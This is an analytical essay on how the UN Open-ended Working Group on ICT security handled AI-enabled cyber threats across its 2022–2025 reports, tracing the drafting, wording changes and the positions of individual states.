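# How the UN Open-ended Working Group on ICT security treated AI-enabled cyber threats

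## The working group, its mandate and the records it left

The UN's Open-ended Working Group (OEWG) on the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs) was a negotiating body on cybersecurity between states. It ran from 2021 to 2025 and was open to all member states. The group adopted a progress report each July from 2022 to 2024 and a final report in July 2025. The threats sections of the 2022 and 2023 reports do not mention artificial intelligence (AI) by name. The 2024 report was the first to address it, according to Digital Watch's *OEWG adopts third annual progress report (APR)*. The final report has two paragraphs on AI.

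### Origins and the consensus rule

Russia first raised ICT security in the General Assembly in 1998. From 2004, small panels of officials from selected countries, called Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), worked on the issue. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts six GGEs, four of which agreed on a substantive report. The last had experts from 25 states and finished in May 2021. The first Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), which was open to every member state, ran alongside it from 2019 to March 2021. The 2021–2025 OEWG took over from both.

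The General Assembly created the working group on 31 December 2020 by resolution 75/240, based on a Russian draft. The group could act only by consensus, but states were divided over creating it. In the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, states voted separately on the paragraph that set up the group and kept it by 92 votes to 52, with 24 abstentions, according to a United Nations meeting summary. The catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2020) gives the final count in the full Assembly as 92 to 50, with 21 abstentions. The Assembly files almost everything on the subject under that heading, so readers can tell the papers apart only by year and document number.

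In June 2021 the states elected Burhan Gafoor of Singapore as Chair by acclamation, and he chaired all eleven week-long substantive sessions from December 2021 to July 2025. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, a volume from the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, divide the sessions into four cycles. Each cycle had one or two sessions of general discussion, then a July session at which states negotiated a draft report. Companies, universities and civil society groups could attend, speak at a dedicated session and submit papers. Under the rules in the first progress report, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2022), any member state could object to a non-governmental organisation's participation, and only states could negotiate.

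The group adopted the procedure of the Assembly's Main Committees, which do vote, but bound itself to act by consensus, meaning that a text passes only if no state objects to it. Any delegation could therefore hold up any sentence. There was a real risk that the talks would fail, as GGEs had broken up without a report in 2004 and again in 2017. *Shaky consensus at the OEWG*, written for Global Partners Digital by an observer at the July 2023 session, suggests that the second progress report was only narrowly agreed. But a state that held out over one line also risked losing everything it liked in the rest of the document.

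*Existing and potential threats*, a chapter of the UNIDIR volume (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026), describes several cases in which the rule shaped the text. Kenya proposed a voluntary UN repository of cyber threats, where states could share technical traces of common attacks and ways to counter them without accusing anyone. Delegations as varied as Argentina, India and Germany showed interest, but others feared that the repository would become politicised, and the proposal appears in none of the adopted reports. In another case, wording was weakened rather than dropped entirely. Some delegations wanted the final report to describe how the line between state and criminal hackers had blurred, while Russia, Cuba and China resisted wording that might imply state responsibility. On this point, the final report says only that ICT crime could grow serious enough to affect international peace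 and security. The European Union and Switzerland regretted that the stronger wording was lost.

In such cases, the adopted text contains only what the most reluctant state would accept. A topic's absence from a report is therefore weak evidence of what states thought about it, or even of what most of them said.

### The mandate on threats

The mandate is in the first operative paragraph of resolution 75/240, published as the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2021). The Assembly gave priority to developing rules, norms and principles for state behaviour. It also told the group to continue studying existing and potential threats to information security, "inter alia, data security", and to consider how states might counter them together. The group was to develop norms and establish a regular dialogue, but only to study threats, with the aim of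 reaching common understandings.

"Inter alia" means "among other things", so data security is an example and the list stays open. The paragraph neither mentions AI nor excludes it. Data security gained little from being named in the mandate. China submitted a Global Initiative on Data Security in December 2021. Syria and Russia spoke in favour, the EU and the United Kingdom were critical, and Persi Paoli and colleagues found minimal progress on the topic in the first progress report. That report's paragraph on data security only quotes the mandate. States linked data security to AI only in 2024, when they began to write about the data used to train models.

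The resolution's title limits the mandate with its closing words, "in the context of international security". The United Nations' *Final Substantive Report* (2021), from the first OEWG, had explained that UN work under this heading concerns peace, stability and the prevention of conflict, and that future talks should not duplicate what other UN bodies do on other digital issues. On that reading, the mandate covers an AI system that helps one state's hackers break into another's power grid, but not a biased hiring tool. Many of governments' worries about AI, such as machine-assisted fraud or fake video in an election campaign, fall somewhere in between, and states later disagreed over whether the group should discuss AI at all.

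### The parts of the reports and their force

The reports follow the mandate item by item. After an introduction come sections on:

- existing and potential threats;
- rules, norms and principles of responsible state behaviour;
- international law;
- confidence-building measures, meaning steps such as a directory of contacts that help states avoid misreading each other;
- capacity-building, meaning help for states with fewer means;
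- regular institutional dialogue, the UN's phrase for where and how the talks should continue.

The section in which a subject appears affects whether states are expected to act on it. The 2022 threats section has six descriptive paragraphs followed by two "recommended next steps", both of which commit states to further discussion. A sentence about AI in the descriptive paragraphs identifies a danger, but it does not call on states to act unless a norm, a confidence-building measure or a next step also addresses that danger. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that the first OEWG left its successor no clear recommendation on threats. They tentatively suggest that this is why the second group treated threats as background to its other work and never as an item to take forward separately.

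None of the reports is a treaty, and the 11 norms on which they build are voluntary, non-binding and do not change states' rights and duties under international law. The reports carry political weight because the General Assembly endorsed the first OEWG's report in decision 75/564, as UNODA notes, and the third progress report in a United Nations text of 2024. States have also repeatedly promised, most recently in the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report*, to be guided by the OEWG and GGE reports in their use of ICTs. A state does not break the law merely by ignoring a report, but other states can point out that it accepted the text.

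In the final report, states declared that the three progress reports build on each other and that all four documents together will be the foundation for the Global Mechanism, the permanent body that followed. Delegations can therefore quote a sentence for years once it is in a report, which helps explain why they fight over single phrases.

### The language of 2021

The working group started from wording in the last GGE's report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021), document A/76/135. In paragraph 11, the experts wrote that new and emerging technologies "are expanding development opportunities", but warned that they also enlarge the attack surface, the points at which an intruder might get in. A third sentence concerned operational technology, the computers that run machinery, and the connected devices of the Internet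 of Things. The experts also mentioned new technologies in passages on human rights and supply-chain risk, but they never named AI in the report.

In 2022 states copied the first two of those sentences word for word into the first progress report, with a footnote to paragraph 11, and left out the third. Their text was, if anything, vaguer than its source. UNIDIR's *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (2026) describes a wider pattern that this copying fits, in which states spent the early sessions on most agenda items reaffirming what earlier groups had agreed and turned to newer proposals only afterwards.

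The consensus report of the first OEWG, from March 2021, does not contain the term either, but an earlier draft mentioned machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's language models. The United Nations' *Draft substantive report (zero draft)* (2021), the first version that the Chair put before delegations, in January 2021, listed technological trends that might help attackers, beginning with "progress in machine learning and quantum computing". It also recorded a concern about growing automation and autonomy in ICT operations. By March both passages were in the Chair's summary instead of the report. The United Nations printed the summary as a second annex to the same document, A/75/816. The Chair issued it on his own responsibility and cautioned readers against taking it for the consensus view of states, so its passage on machine learning is not an agreed UN position.

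The zero draft divided its threats section into "discussions" and "conclusions". The sentence on machine learning was under "discussions", and it moved to the summary along with most of that material. The two versions therefore do not show that any delegation objected to machine learning. The consensus text kept the general principle that the concern is the misuse of technologies, not the technologies themselves.

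### Reading the records

The adopted reports show what every state was willing to accept, but not how strongly any state supported it. The reporting verbs give some indication of that support. The zero draft of 2021 is the best guide to these verbs because it states that each section will begin with views expressed and move on to areas of agreement. Nearly every paragraph under agreement has "States agreed", while those under views usually have "Some States expressed concern" or a concern attributed to no one. The principle about misuse moved from views to agreement. In January states were "underscoring" it during discussion, and by March they had "concluded" it.

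Later reports lack this division, so a reader has to check the wording of each sentence. "States expressed concern", without a "some", attributes a worry to the membership as a whole, though it commits nobody to a remedy. "States noted" means that the membership registered a point without judging it. "It was also noted" doesn't identify who made the point. It may have been one delegation or a hundred, and the phrase guarantees only that nobody insisted on removing it. "Recalled" usually signals language carried over from an earlier text. Some sentences, including the one on new technologies that states took from the GGE, have no reporting verb and present their content as fact. Small differences between similar verbs mean little. It matters more whether a sentence names a speaker, and whether that speaker is "States" or "some States".

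Only the statements and drafts show who wanted a sentence and who resisted it. Dominioni and Persi Paoli count 3,210 interventions, 912 written statements and 198 working papers over 105 meetings, with more than 279 hours of video. Their volume is the fullest guide to these records, but it has to be read with some care. Its chapters support most claims by naming a few delegations after "for example", so they don't show how many states held a view. Speakers also differ in how many states they represent. Nicaragua once spoke for a group of twelve that included China, Russia and Iran, and the European Union once spoke for 36. The volume also contains errors. For example, a timeline dates the last session to 21–25 July 2025, but a photograph caption on the page before it gives 7–11 July, as does IISD, a policy institute that reported on the talks.

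Successive drafts show when a phrase was added or removed. CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report* reports that the Chair issued a zero draft of the final report and then a revised version, Rev.1, before the last session. Comparing drafts seldom reveals who caused a change, and it is easy to guess the motive wrongly, as the machine-learning sentence of 2021 shows. The evidence that a delegation caused a change is stronger when the delegation asked for that edit on the record and the next draft contains it.

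States can also file an explanation of position, a statement of how they read a text they have just helped to adopt. The United Nations (2021) compendium of these statements on the first OEWG's report fills 91 pages, which gives some idea of how much states can disagree about a text they adopted by consensus. Each statement is good evidence of that state's reservations but no evidence of how other states read the text, because no other state has agreed to it.

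Later meetings can also show how delegations use the AI paragraphs. Delegations in the Global Mechanism, which first met in March 2026, may quote the paragraphs, build proposals on them or leave them unmentioned. Their choices would help show the paragraphs' value in ways the negotiators of July 2025 could not have known. So far, there is less than a year of these meetings to examine.

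## What the four adopted reports say about AI

The four reports mention AI by name in only four paragraphs, all in the sections on existing and potential threats. Two are in the third progress report, the United Nations' *Report of the open-ended working group* (2024, A/79/214), and two are in the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025, A/80/257). In the first two progress reports, which have the same title as the third (2022, A/77/275; 2023, A/78/265), states wrote about "new and emerging technologies" without saying whether they meant AI.

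Each document has two sets of paragraph numbers, one for the procedural opening and one for the annex, which contains the negotiated text. The table uses the annex numbers, as states do when they cite earlier reports.

| | 2022 report | 2023 report | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 11 and 13 | 17 | 22–24 | 26–27 |
| Technology named | None | Operational technology and the Internet of Things, but not AI | AI, machine learning, quantum computing | AI, large language models, generative models, quantum computing, the Internet of Things, cloud computing |
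| Harm described | Larger attack surface, new vectors and vulnerabilities | The same, with possible implications for international security | New vectors and vulnerabilities; faster, better-targeted, more numerous and more damaging attacks; cascading and unintended harm | Vulnerabilities; lower barriers to entry; AI-generated malware and deepfakes |
| Benefit described | Development opportunities | Development opportunities | Development opportunities; stronger security, resilience and networks; quicker response to incidents | Development opportunities; "security solutions"; "exponential opportunities" |
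| Data language | The mandate's reference to data security | Data protection and data security matter more as data accumulate | The same, plus concern for the data that train models used in ICT security | The same, now naming AI as a source of data; training data of AI models in general |
| Action asked for | None specific to new technologies | None specific to new technologies | Understand the risks better; secure the technologies throughout their life cycle; promote peaceful use | Ensure the safety and security of AI systems and training data; prepare for post-quantum cryptography |

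### From unnamed technologies to AI

In paragraph 11 of the 2022 report, states wrote that new technologies "expand the attack surface" and create new vectors, or routes an attacker might use to get in. They took this paragraph from the governmental experts. It could apply equally to AI, quantum computers or internet-connected cameras.

In 2023 states repeated the passage in paragraph 17. They put "States noted" in front of the first sentence, which they had previously stated as fact. They added that the new vulnerabilities could affect the use of ICTs in the context of international security, which tied the passage more closely to the mandate. They also restored the experts' point about operational technology and the Internet of Things, which they had left out a year earlier, so the technologies named in the 2023 report are industrial machinery and connected devices.

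Persi Paoli and colleagues describe how delegations began discussing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the 2023 sessions. Annex D of the 2023 report lists the working papers that states had submitted by 27 July 2023, but AI does not appear in any of their titles.

States first named AI in paragraph 22 of the 2024 report. The paragraph opens by stating that technologies "are neutral in and of themselves", which is close to the 2021 principle that misuse is the problem. It then gives AI and quantum computing as examples of new and emerging technologies. However, it describes the danger more cautiously than before. It drops the phrase about the attack surface, and it says the technologies "could potentially have implications" by creating new openings for attackers, whereas the earlier wording said that they did create them. The texts alone can't show whether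 states softened the sentence because it now covered AI by name.

The next sentence added a new warning that such technologies could make malicious ICT activity faster and better targeted. Its footnote cites paragraph 11 of the 2022 report and the experts' original, which UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, but neither mentions speed or targeting. The footnote probably belongs to the older wording in the previous sentence. A reader who relied on the footnote would date the warning about speed three years too early.

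Paragraph 23 of the 2024 report is the fullest passage on AI in the four reports. In it, states first treat AI as something to protect, expressing "particular concern" about the safety and security of AI systems and of the data used to train them. They didn't explain what danger they had in mind, but one well-known possibility is data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. They also didn't define "safety" or "security", although AI developers often use "safety" for harm that a system causes through its own behaviour and "security" for interference from outside.

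The paragraph next covers defenders' use of AI, which can improve ICT security and resilience, speed up incident response and strengthen networks. It then covers attackers' use of AI, which states said "is likely to increase the volume and heighten the impact" of attacks. They expected AI to do this by improving existing "tactics, techniques and procedures" (the ways attackers work), so the attacks would be of familiar kinds. States added that such operations might raise the risk of cascading effects, in which the failure of one system brings down others, and cause unintended harm to people and critical infrastructure.

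At the end of the paragraph, states stressed the need to better understand the risks of new technologies, including AI, and to strengthen security throughout the technologies' life cycle. They also said that promoting peaceful uses is in every state's interest.

The 2024 text also contains the term "machine learning", which the first OEWG had kept out of its 2021 consensus report. States did not use the term in the final report a year later.

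Delegations raised autonomous decision-making and bias in training data during 2023, according to Persi Paoli and colleagues, but neither concern appears in any of the four reports. The 2024 report also doesn't mention autonomous cyber attacks, although Digital Watch lists the risk of such attacks among the points the report emphasised.

### What states added and dropped in 2025

Paragraphs 22 to 24 of the 2024 report contain eleven sentences on new technologies and data, while the corresponding paragraphs of the final report, 26 and 27, contain seven. The later passage is more specific about techniques but less specific about consequences.

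The 2025 report's main addition is a sentence on large language models and generative models, the wider class of systems that produce text, images, sound or code. These models "have also reduced barriers to entry" for malicious ICT activity, including through AI-generated malware and deepfakes, which are forged recordings or images that pass for real ones. States had written in 2024 about how much damage attacks might do, while the new sentence is about who can carry them out, since a person with little training may now manage what once took an expert. It is also stronger in one respect, because it records something that has already happened, whereas the 2024 report said AI was "likely" to make attacks worse.

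The mention of deepfakes also broadens the subject a little, because a deepfake, unlike malware, deceives a person and need not involve breaking into a computer. States may have been thinking of a cloned voice that persuades an employee to hand over a password, or of a false video meant to unsettle another country's politics. Paragraph 22 of the final report, which deals with covert information campaigns between states, would have been a natural place to clarify this, but it does not mention AI or deepfakes.

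States left out a good deal of the 2024 wording:

- the warning that new technologies could increase the speed and improve the targeting of attacks;
- the forecast that AI would increase their volume and impact;
- the sentence on cascading effects and unintended harm;
- the list of defensive uses, which shrank to the two words "security solutions";
- the need to understand the risks of AI better;
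- the calls for security throughout the life cycle of new technologies and for their peaceful use.

The requests in the last item seem to survive in a wider form. Paragraph 15 of the final report contains a new call to promote the peaceful use of ICTs in general, and paragraph 23 contains a new passage on building security into ICT products and services throughout their life cycle. The texts don't prove that these passages came from the earlier requests. An AI system would presumably count as an ICT product, but paragraph 23 does not specify this.

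The final report includes general sentences on cascading effects and on deepening the understanding of threats, in paragraphs 17 and 29. These do not replace the dropped sentences on AI, because the 2024 report already had similar general sentences alongside them. The final report has no equivalent to the 2024 report's text on the speed, targeting, volume and impact of AI-enabled attacks.

The new sentence on language models is also attributed less clearly than much of what it replaced. It opens "It was also noted", which names no speaker, while the 2024 forecast of more numerous and more damaging attacks opened "States also highlighted". The membership therefore did not expressly adopt the final report's most detailed sentence on AI as its own view. This is only a modest reason for caution, because paragraph 24 of the same report uses similar wording about ransomware ("particular concern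 was expressed"), and few readers would conclude that states doubted its danger.

The wording on protecting AI itself became firmer. In 2024 states had expressed concern about the safety and security of AI systems and training data, and in 2025 they "underscored the need to ensure" both. They did not indicate who should do this or how. The only concrete technical measure in paragraph 26 is post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. States called for its development and deployment, and for preparations to migrate to it. They introduced the call with "thus", directly after a sentence about risks from the "intersection of new technologies", so it reads like a conclusion from everything before it, although new encryption would do little about deepfakes or malware written by a language model.

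### Whether the dropped sentences still count

The final report omits the 2024 wording but does not withdraw it. Paragraph 3 keeps the three progress reports as part of the foundation for later talks, and states reaffirmed them in paragraph 5. In paragraph 14, part of the threats section, states also recalled the threats identified in each of the earlier reports. A delegation that wants to discuss how AI increases the volume of attacks can therefore cite paragraph 23 of A/79/214 and point out that every state reaffirmed the document in July 2025.

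The footnotes offer some support for a more sceptical reading. The threats section of the 2024 report has sixteen numbered paragraphs after its introduction, and the final report cites thirteen of them as sources for its wording. It does not cite paragraph 23, the main paragraph on AI. A delegation that disliked that paragraph could argue that states knew about it and chose to carry forward the paragraphs around it instead.

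The first reading has more support in the text, because no provision of the final report limits the reaffirmation to the paragraphs in the footnotes. This reading is strongest for the dangers, which paragraph 14 covers directly. The need to understand AI risks better is a task rather than a threat, so its reaffirmation depends on the more general language of paragraphs 3 and 5. Its omission also matters more in practice, because states can still draw on a warning in an old document but are more likely to forget a task they no longer repeat.

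### Data security and training data

The second group's mandate added the words "inter alia, data security". According to the United Nations' *Report of the Open-ended Working Group* (2021), the first group's mandate covered threats to information security without singling out data. Even so, states only quoted the new words in the 2022 report.

In paragraph 17 of the 2023 report, states linked the "growth and aggregation of data" around new technologies to the increasing relevance of data protection and data security. They did not elaborate, but presumably the concern is that the more data a service gathers in one place, the more a single breach exposes. The 2024 report repeats the 2023 sentence as a separate paragraph, number 24.

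In paragraph 23 of that report, states raised a separate concern about training data. Thieves want aggregated data for the information they contain. Training data also shape how a model behaves, so an attacker may do more harm by altering them than by stealing them. States limited this concern to models "as used in the context of ICT security". On a natural reading, that covers the data used to train a model that scans a network for intruders, but not one that helps a hospital read X-rays.

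The final report omits this limit and refers simply to "the data used to train AI models". Taken alone, the phrase covers the hospital's model as well. But in paragraph 14 states recalled that they were considering ICT threats only in the context of international security, which restricts the whole section. Paragraph 12 of the 2024 report contains the same general restriction, so the 2024 sentence on training data had two limits and the 2025 sentence has one. The change gives delegations more room to raise the security of AI models used outside cybersecurity, but it does not bring every dispute about training data, such as those over copyright or consent, into the mandate.

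Paragraph 27 of the final report contains the first sentence in the four reports to mention both AI and "data security", the term used in the mandate. That sentence names the Internet of Things, AI and cloud computing as technologies associated with the growth of data. Like the 2023 report, the paragraph concludes that data security is increasingly relevant. None of the reports defines data security or distinguishes it from data protection.

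### Where AI is absent

The final report mentions AI only in paragraphs 26 and 27. The sections on norms, international law, confidence-building measures, capacity-building and regular dialogue do not mention it, and neither does Annex I, which sets out further details of the Global Mechanism. The 2024 report, adopted a year earlier, mentions AI only in paragraphs 22 and 23, and not in any of its three annexes. The 2023 report and its four annexes do not mention AI by name.

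Annex A of the 2024 report, a voluntary checklist for putting the 11 norms into practice, comes closest to an exception. Under the norm on human rights, it suggests that states consider the implications of "new and emerging technologies". Under the norm on supply chains, it suggests that they weigh the benefits and risks of new technologies and adopt safeguards for data and privacy. All three suggestions carry footnotes to the experts' 2021 report, so they predate the debate on language models and are not specific to AI.

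In the threats section of the 2024 report, states mentioned AI by name for the first time and described a growing market for commercially available intrusion capabilities, which are hacking tools and services that companies and others sell. In paragraph 34(f) of the 2025 final report, they proposed steps under the supply-chain norm to ensure that the development, sale and use of such tools are consistent with international law. They could have made an equivalent proposal for AI models that can produce malware, a use named in paragraph 26, but they did not.

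The norms still apply to AI-enabled attacks even though they don't mention AI. The norm against damaging another state's critical infrastructure applies whether or not the attacker used AI. Under the supply-chain norm, states should prevent the spread of malicious ICT tools, which on any ordinary reading include AI-generated malware. A state could reasonably hold that technology-neutral rules need no AI clause.

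That argument is weaker for questions that AI makes harder. In the 2024 report, states worried about unintended harm from AI-enabled operations, but they did not discuss, there or in the final report, how the law on state responsibility would treat damage that nobody planned. The argument is also weaker for practical help. Paragraph 53(d) of the final report includes proposals to mentor emergency response teams in forensic analysis and incident management, and to give developing countries access to defensive tools, but it does not offer governments with few specialists any training on the AI-generated malware mentioned in paragraph 26.

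## Which states pressed for AI language and which resisted

Small, middle-sized and large states supported discussing AI, and their support did not follow the usual split between Western countries and Russia's partners. Resistance was narrower. In 2023 China, Russia and a group represented by Nicaragua argued that the subject was outside the working group's mandate, and the United States sided with Russia on a related question. By 2025 Russia was instead objecting to making AI a separate topic. The record is much clearer about who held these views than about who drafted the text that states adopted.

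### What states said about AI

The fourth session opened on 6 March 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That day El Salvador (2023) described how quickly AI chatbots had improved and argued that their mass use made malicious use more likely. It also said AI can help defenders, especially small security teams, by shortening response times. It thought it was too early to understand every effect on international security, but asked for more study of whether to regulate or ban some uses, including military ones that limit human control.

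El Salvador also asked for the next report to mention ransomware (malware that locks a victim's data until someone pays), but it did not ask for a sentence on AI. Most of the evidence concerns states raising AI in debate, which is different from pressing for AI language.

Persi Paoli and colleagues also cite Germany, Kenya, Singapore and Mauritius on language models in that session, and Japan, France and others on related points. The table lists the main arguments, the states they cite for each, and the report in which each argument first appeared.

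| Argument | States cited | First adopted |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems create new vulnerabilities | El Salvador, Kenya (March 2023); United Kingdom (December 2023) | 2024 |
| AI lowers the barriers to entry for attackers | Malaysia (March 2023); Germany (March 2024); Portugal (December 2024) | 2025 |
| AI increases the speed and scale of attacks | El Salvador, Japan (March 2023); Croatia (March 2024) | 2024 |
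| AI produces deepfakes | Bangladesh (March 2023); Ghana (December 2023) | 2025 |
| Training data may be biased | Germany, Australia (March 2023) | Never |
| AI may make decisions autonomously | El Salvador, Germany, Czechia, Japan, France (March 2023) | Never |
| AI helps defenders | El Salvador, Malaysia (March 2023); United States, Israel (December 2023); Uruguay, Switzerland, Latvia (March 2024); South Africa (December 2024); Albania (February 2025) | 2024 |

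At least one state made each of these arguments in March 2023, sixteen months before states named AI in a report, so the delay was not due to a lack of ideas.

Some of the speeches cited only loosely match the arguments attributed to them. Persi Paoli and colleagues cite El Salvador's March 2023 speech for the argument about speed and scale, which they illustrate with AI-generated malware. In the written version, El Salvador worried about more sophisticated ways of generating attacks but did not mention AI-generated malware. It described the growing volume of attacks as a general trend, and AI as something that could help counter it. The delegate may have departed from the text when speaking, but it is still safer to read a state's own statement before crediting it with a particular argument.

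Bangladesh was among the states that pressed hardest on deepfakes. In December 2023 its Permanent Mission to the UN linked them to disinformation, identity theft and a loss of trust in the media. At the next session, in March 2024, the mission described AI-driven disinformation as a danger to democratic processes and even to "the very existence of humanity itself". The final report included little of what Bangladesh had raised.

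Digital Watch's *OEWG's seventh substantive session* lists AI, ransomware and election interference as the top three threats that delegations discussed in March 2024.

### The mandate objection

Persi Paoli and colleagues report that China raised the objection in March and July 2023, and that Russia and Nicaragua's group raised it in July. These states were concerned that the working group was taking up the work of other UN processes. The chapter does not name those processes.

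CADE's *OEWG's fifth substantive session*, a summary of the July 2023 talks, names states for and against a proposed special meeting on emerging technologies, notably AI, quantum computing and cloud technology. New Zealand, South Africa, the Netherlands, Czechia, Ireland, Croatia, Singapore, Vietnam, Belgium and Bangladesh were in favour. Russia and the United States opposed it, arguing that several UN initiatives already covered these technologies, such as the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. That group discusses weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

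The objectors' written position was more general. Ten states, including Belarus, China, Russia, Iran and Nicaragua, asked the Chair to delete issues outside the mandate from the draft, in the *Joint statement by the Republic of Belarus, the Republic of Burundi* (24 July 2023). They did not mention AI or other UN processes.

The objection had some basis, because the first OEWG had warned against duplicating the work of other UN bodies, and El Salvador's call to study limits on military AI was close to the subject of the autonomous weapons talks. Several other delegations had raised autonomous decision-making. But experts on autonomous weapons have little reason to discuss malware written with a chatbot, or how a small security team might use AI to detect intruders.

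Austria replied by proposing a discussion focused on how these technologies affect cybersecurity. This answers most of the objection, because it leaves weapons to the weapons experts and keeps the part that no other security forum had clearly taken up. States did not agree to the special meeting in 2023 and settled for one on ICT threats in general, but the later reports are close to Austria's approach. The two arguments in the table that never reached a report, on autonomous decisions and biased data, are also the two that fit most easily into wider debates about AI. That may be a coincidence, but we would expect the same pattern if states had accepted a narrower scope in exchange for naming AI.

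The objectors changed their position, at least in public. They all joined the consensus in July 2024 on a report that names AI, and Persi Paoli and colleagues cite no objection after July 2023 that AI fell outside the group's mandate. When Russia, North Korea and Nicaragua's group complained in 2024 that the agenda was growing too wide, they were objecting to cryptocurrency. Russia had other priorities, however. In December 2023, Irina Tyazhlova opened her *Statement by Representative of the Russian Federation* with the risk of conflict between states.

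Russia raised AI again after the final report was adopted. In the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), it criticised attempts to "split" the agenda into "supposedly independent topics", listing AI first, followed by quantum computing, ransomware and others. It argued that this would widen the technological gap between states, to the disadvantage of those that need help. This objection concerns how the talks are organised, and a state could make it while accepting that AI belongs in them. Russia also continued to pursue military AI as a separate subject, telling the First Committee later in 2025 that it attached great importance to the matter.

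China's position is harder to establish. It filed no separate explanation in 2025, and the joint statement it signed with Russia, Iran and eight other states does not mention AI. The evidence shows only that China did not block the wording.

The concern about overlap had a stronger basis by 2025 than in 2023. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told delegations in February 2025 that states were already discussing AI governance through plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Tenth substantive session of the Open-ended Working Group*. But she also counted the group's work on new threats, including the effects of AI, among its milestones, so she evidently thought the group's work on AI could continue alongside those discussions.

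### China's initiative and the dispute over data security

According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, one aim of China's Global Initiative on Data Security was to regulate the flow of data across borders, which raised questions of state sovereignty. States disagreed about both the proposal and whether the working group was the right place for it.

China, with Syria's support, asked for a more focused discussion of data security in July 2023. According to CADE, the Netherlands replied that "it is not clear how this impacts international security". The United Kingdom, New Zealand, Belgium, Croatia and Malaysia shared the Dutch concerns, so the critics were not all Western. Australia preferred to return to the 2021 wording, and the United States wanted the reference deleted because it might seem to give the issue more importance.

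Both sides thus argued about scope when it suited them. China had the stronger textual case, since the mandate names data security but not AI. Critics could reply that the mandate covers data security only in the context of international security, and that China had not shown that connection.

As a compromise, the Netherlands also suggested mentioning data security in the paragraph on emerging technologies. In paragraph 17 of the UN's 2023 report, states discuss data security alongside new technologies, much as the Netherlands had proposed. CADE's claim that the contested references did not survive is therefore wrong for data security. China kept the term but did not get a separate discussion or any endorsement of its initiative. Nothing in these exchanges connects the initiative to the later wording on AI training data.

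### What the drafts reveal

The 2022 text shows little about states' positions on AI, because they took its passage on new technologies from the governmental experts. The 2023 drafts are more interesting because they probably mentioned AI a year before any adopted report did.

The Chair issued a zero draft on 13 June 2023 and a revised draft on 12 July, according to the CyberPeace Institute's *The second annual progress report of the UN Open-Ended Working Group* (2023). When the session opened on 24 July, Kazakhstan (2023) said of draft paragraphs 14 and 21 that "we consider it right to mention AI". Kazakhstan may have been requesting new wording or approving wording already there. Approval seems more likely, because Kazakhstan proposed replacement text for another paragraph but none for these two.

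CADE's account supports this. It reports that states deleted "any reference to these new technologies", which implies that the draft had contained some. This overstates the result, since paragraph 17 still covers new and emerging technologies in general, though it does not name AI, quantum computing or cloud technology. Deepfakes seem to have had a similar history. CADE reports that references to them drew criticism in July 2023 and were dropped, two years before the word entered the final report.

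The like-minded group may have brought about the removal of the AI reference, but this is not certain. The group asked for deletions on 24 July, and the report adopted four days later did not name AI. On 27 July Belarus and other states listed their objections to the final draft without mentioning AI, which would make sense if the reference had already been removed. They did not mention AI in their explanation of position the next day either. However, the group had never named AI in a written request for deletions, and the United States had also resisted giving emerging technologies a special meeting.

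Similar wording is also poor evidence of authorship. In July 2023 Kazakhstan wrote that AI "could potentially have implications" for the safe use of ICTs, and the same four words appear in the 2024 report's passage on AI. Kazakhstan may have supplied the phrase or borrowed it from the Chair's draft.

The same caution applies to the sentences added in 2024, which Persi Paoli and colleagues do not attribute to any state. El Salvador had spoken of shorter response times in March 2023, and the report mentions quicker responses to incidents. But by the time of the report, Malaysia, the United States and Israel had also described how AI could improve threat detection and response. Only a comparison of the 2024 drafts with states' written proposals could show whose wording the Chair used.

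In 2025 the Chair issued a zero draft, two revisions and a final paper, which states adopted on 11 July. In its explanation of position, El Salvador noted that the text had lost passages on the combined use of ICTs and conventional weapons and on a people-centred approach to ransomware, as well as a list of critical sectors, such as health and energy, that states had agreed in 2024. The final report also lacks much of the 2024 wording on AI. Since agreed language on other threats was cut too, a general effort to shorten and balance the section is at least as plausible a reason as opposition to the AI wording.

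The Chair resisted late additions. Introducing the final paper, he warned that "the more we add, the more we lose the balance", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2025). He had made only "surgical" changes to the previous draft and asked delegations not to propose any more.

El Salvador claimed credit for one phrase in the AI paragraph, welcoming the reference to post-quantum cryptography as its own proposal from earlier sessions. This claim is better evidence of the phrase's origin than a speech making a similar point would be. El Salvador made no such claim about the sentences on AI.

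### What states said after the adoption

The United Nations compendium contains nineteen explanations of position on the final report, and only two, Russia's and Switzerland's, mention AI. The Swiss delegate reported asking an AI model whether the Chair had done a good job and receiving a positive answer.

A few of the other states criticized the text but did not object to its treatment of AI. The United States formally dissociated itself from four paragraphs because they referred to gender or the Sustainable Development Goals, but not from the two paragraphs on AI. El Salvador, an early advocate of discussing AI, listed in detail what it found missing from the threats section, but the list did not include the 2024 wording on AI. Iran complained that the section overlooked several threats, but its examples concerned the responsibilities of private companies and online platforms.

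Cuba came closest to challenging the AI paragraph, paragraph 26, which begins with the idea that ICTs are neutral. Cuba asked for the record to state that "there is no common understanding on the supposed neutrality of ICTs". It did not explain the objection in detail, but went on to argue that states should use ICTs only for peaceful purposes. A delegation that later cites neutrality as settled can expect Cuba to disagree.

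India wanted the discussion to continue. Just before the adoption, it told the meeting that states would need to coordinate more closely on new threats such as AI-powered tools to stay ahead of attackers.

### The limits of UNIDIR's study

Most of what is known about which states said what comes from the chapter by Persi Paoli and colleagues. Its footnotes give the session and meeting for each example, so readers can check them. Its statistics, which rank nine themes in each cycle by how often states' interventions matched lists of keywords, are less useful for AI. Keyword matching cannot separate support from opposition, so a speech objecting to AI as a topic could count towards its prominence just as a warning about AI would. The rankings also don't show how much more often one theme came up than another.

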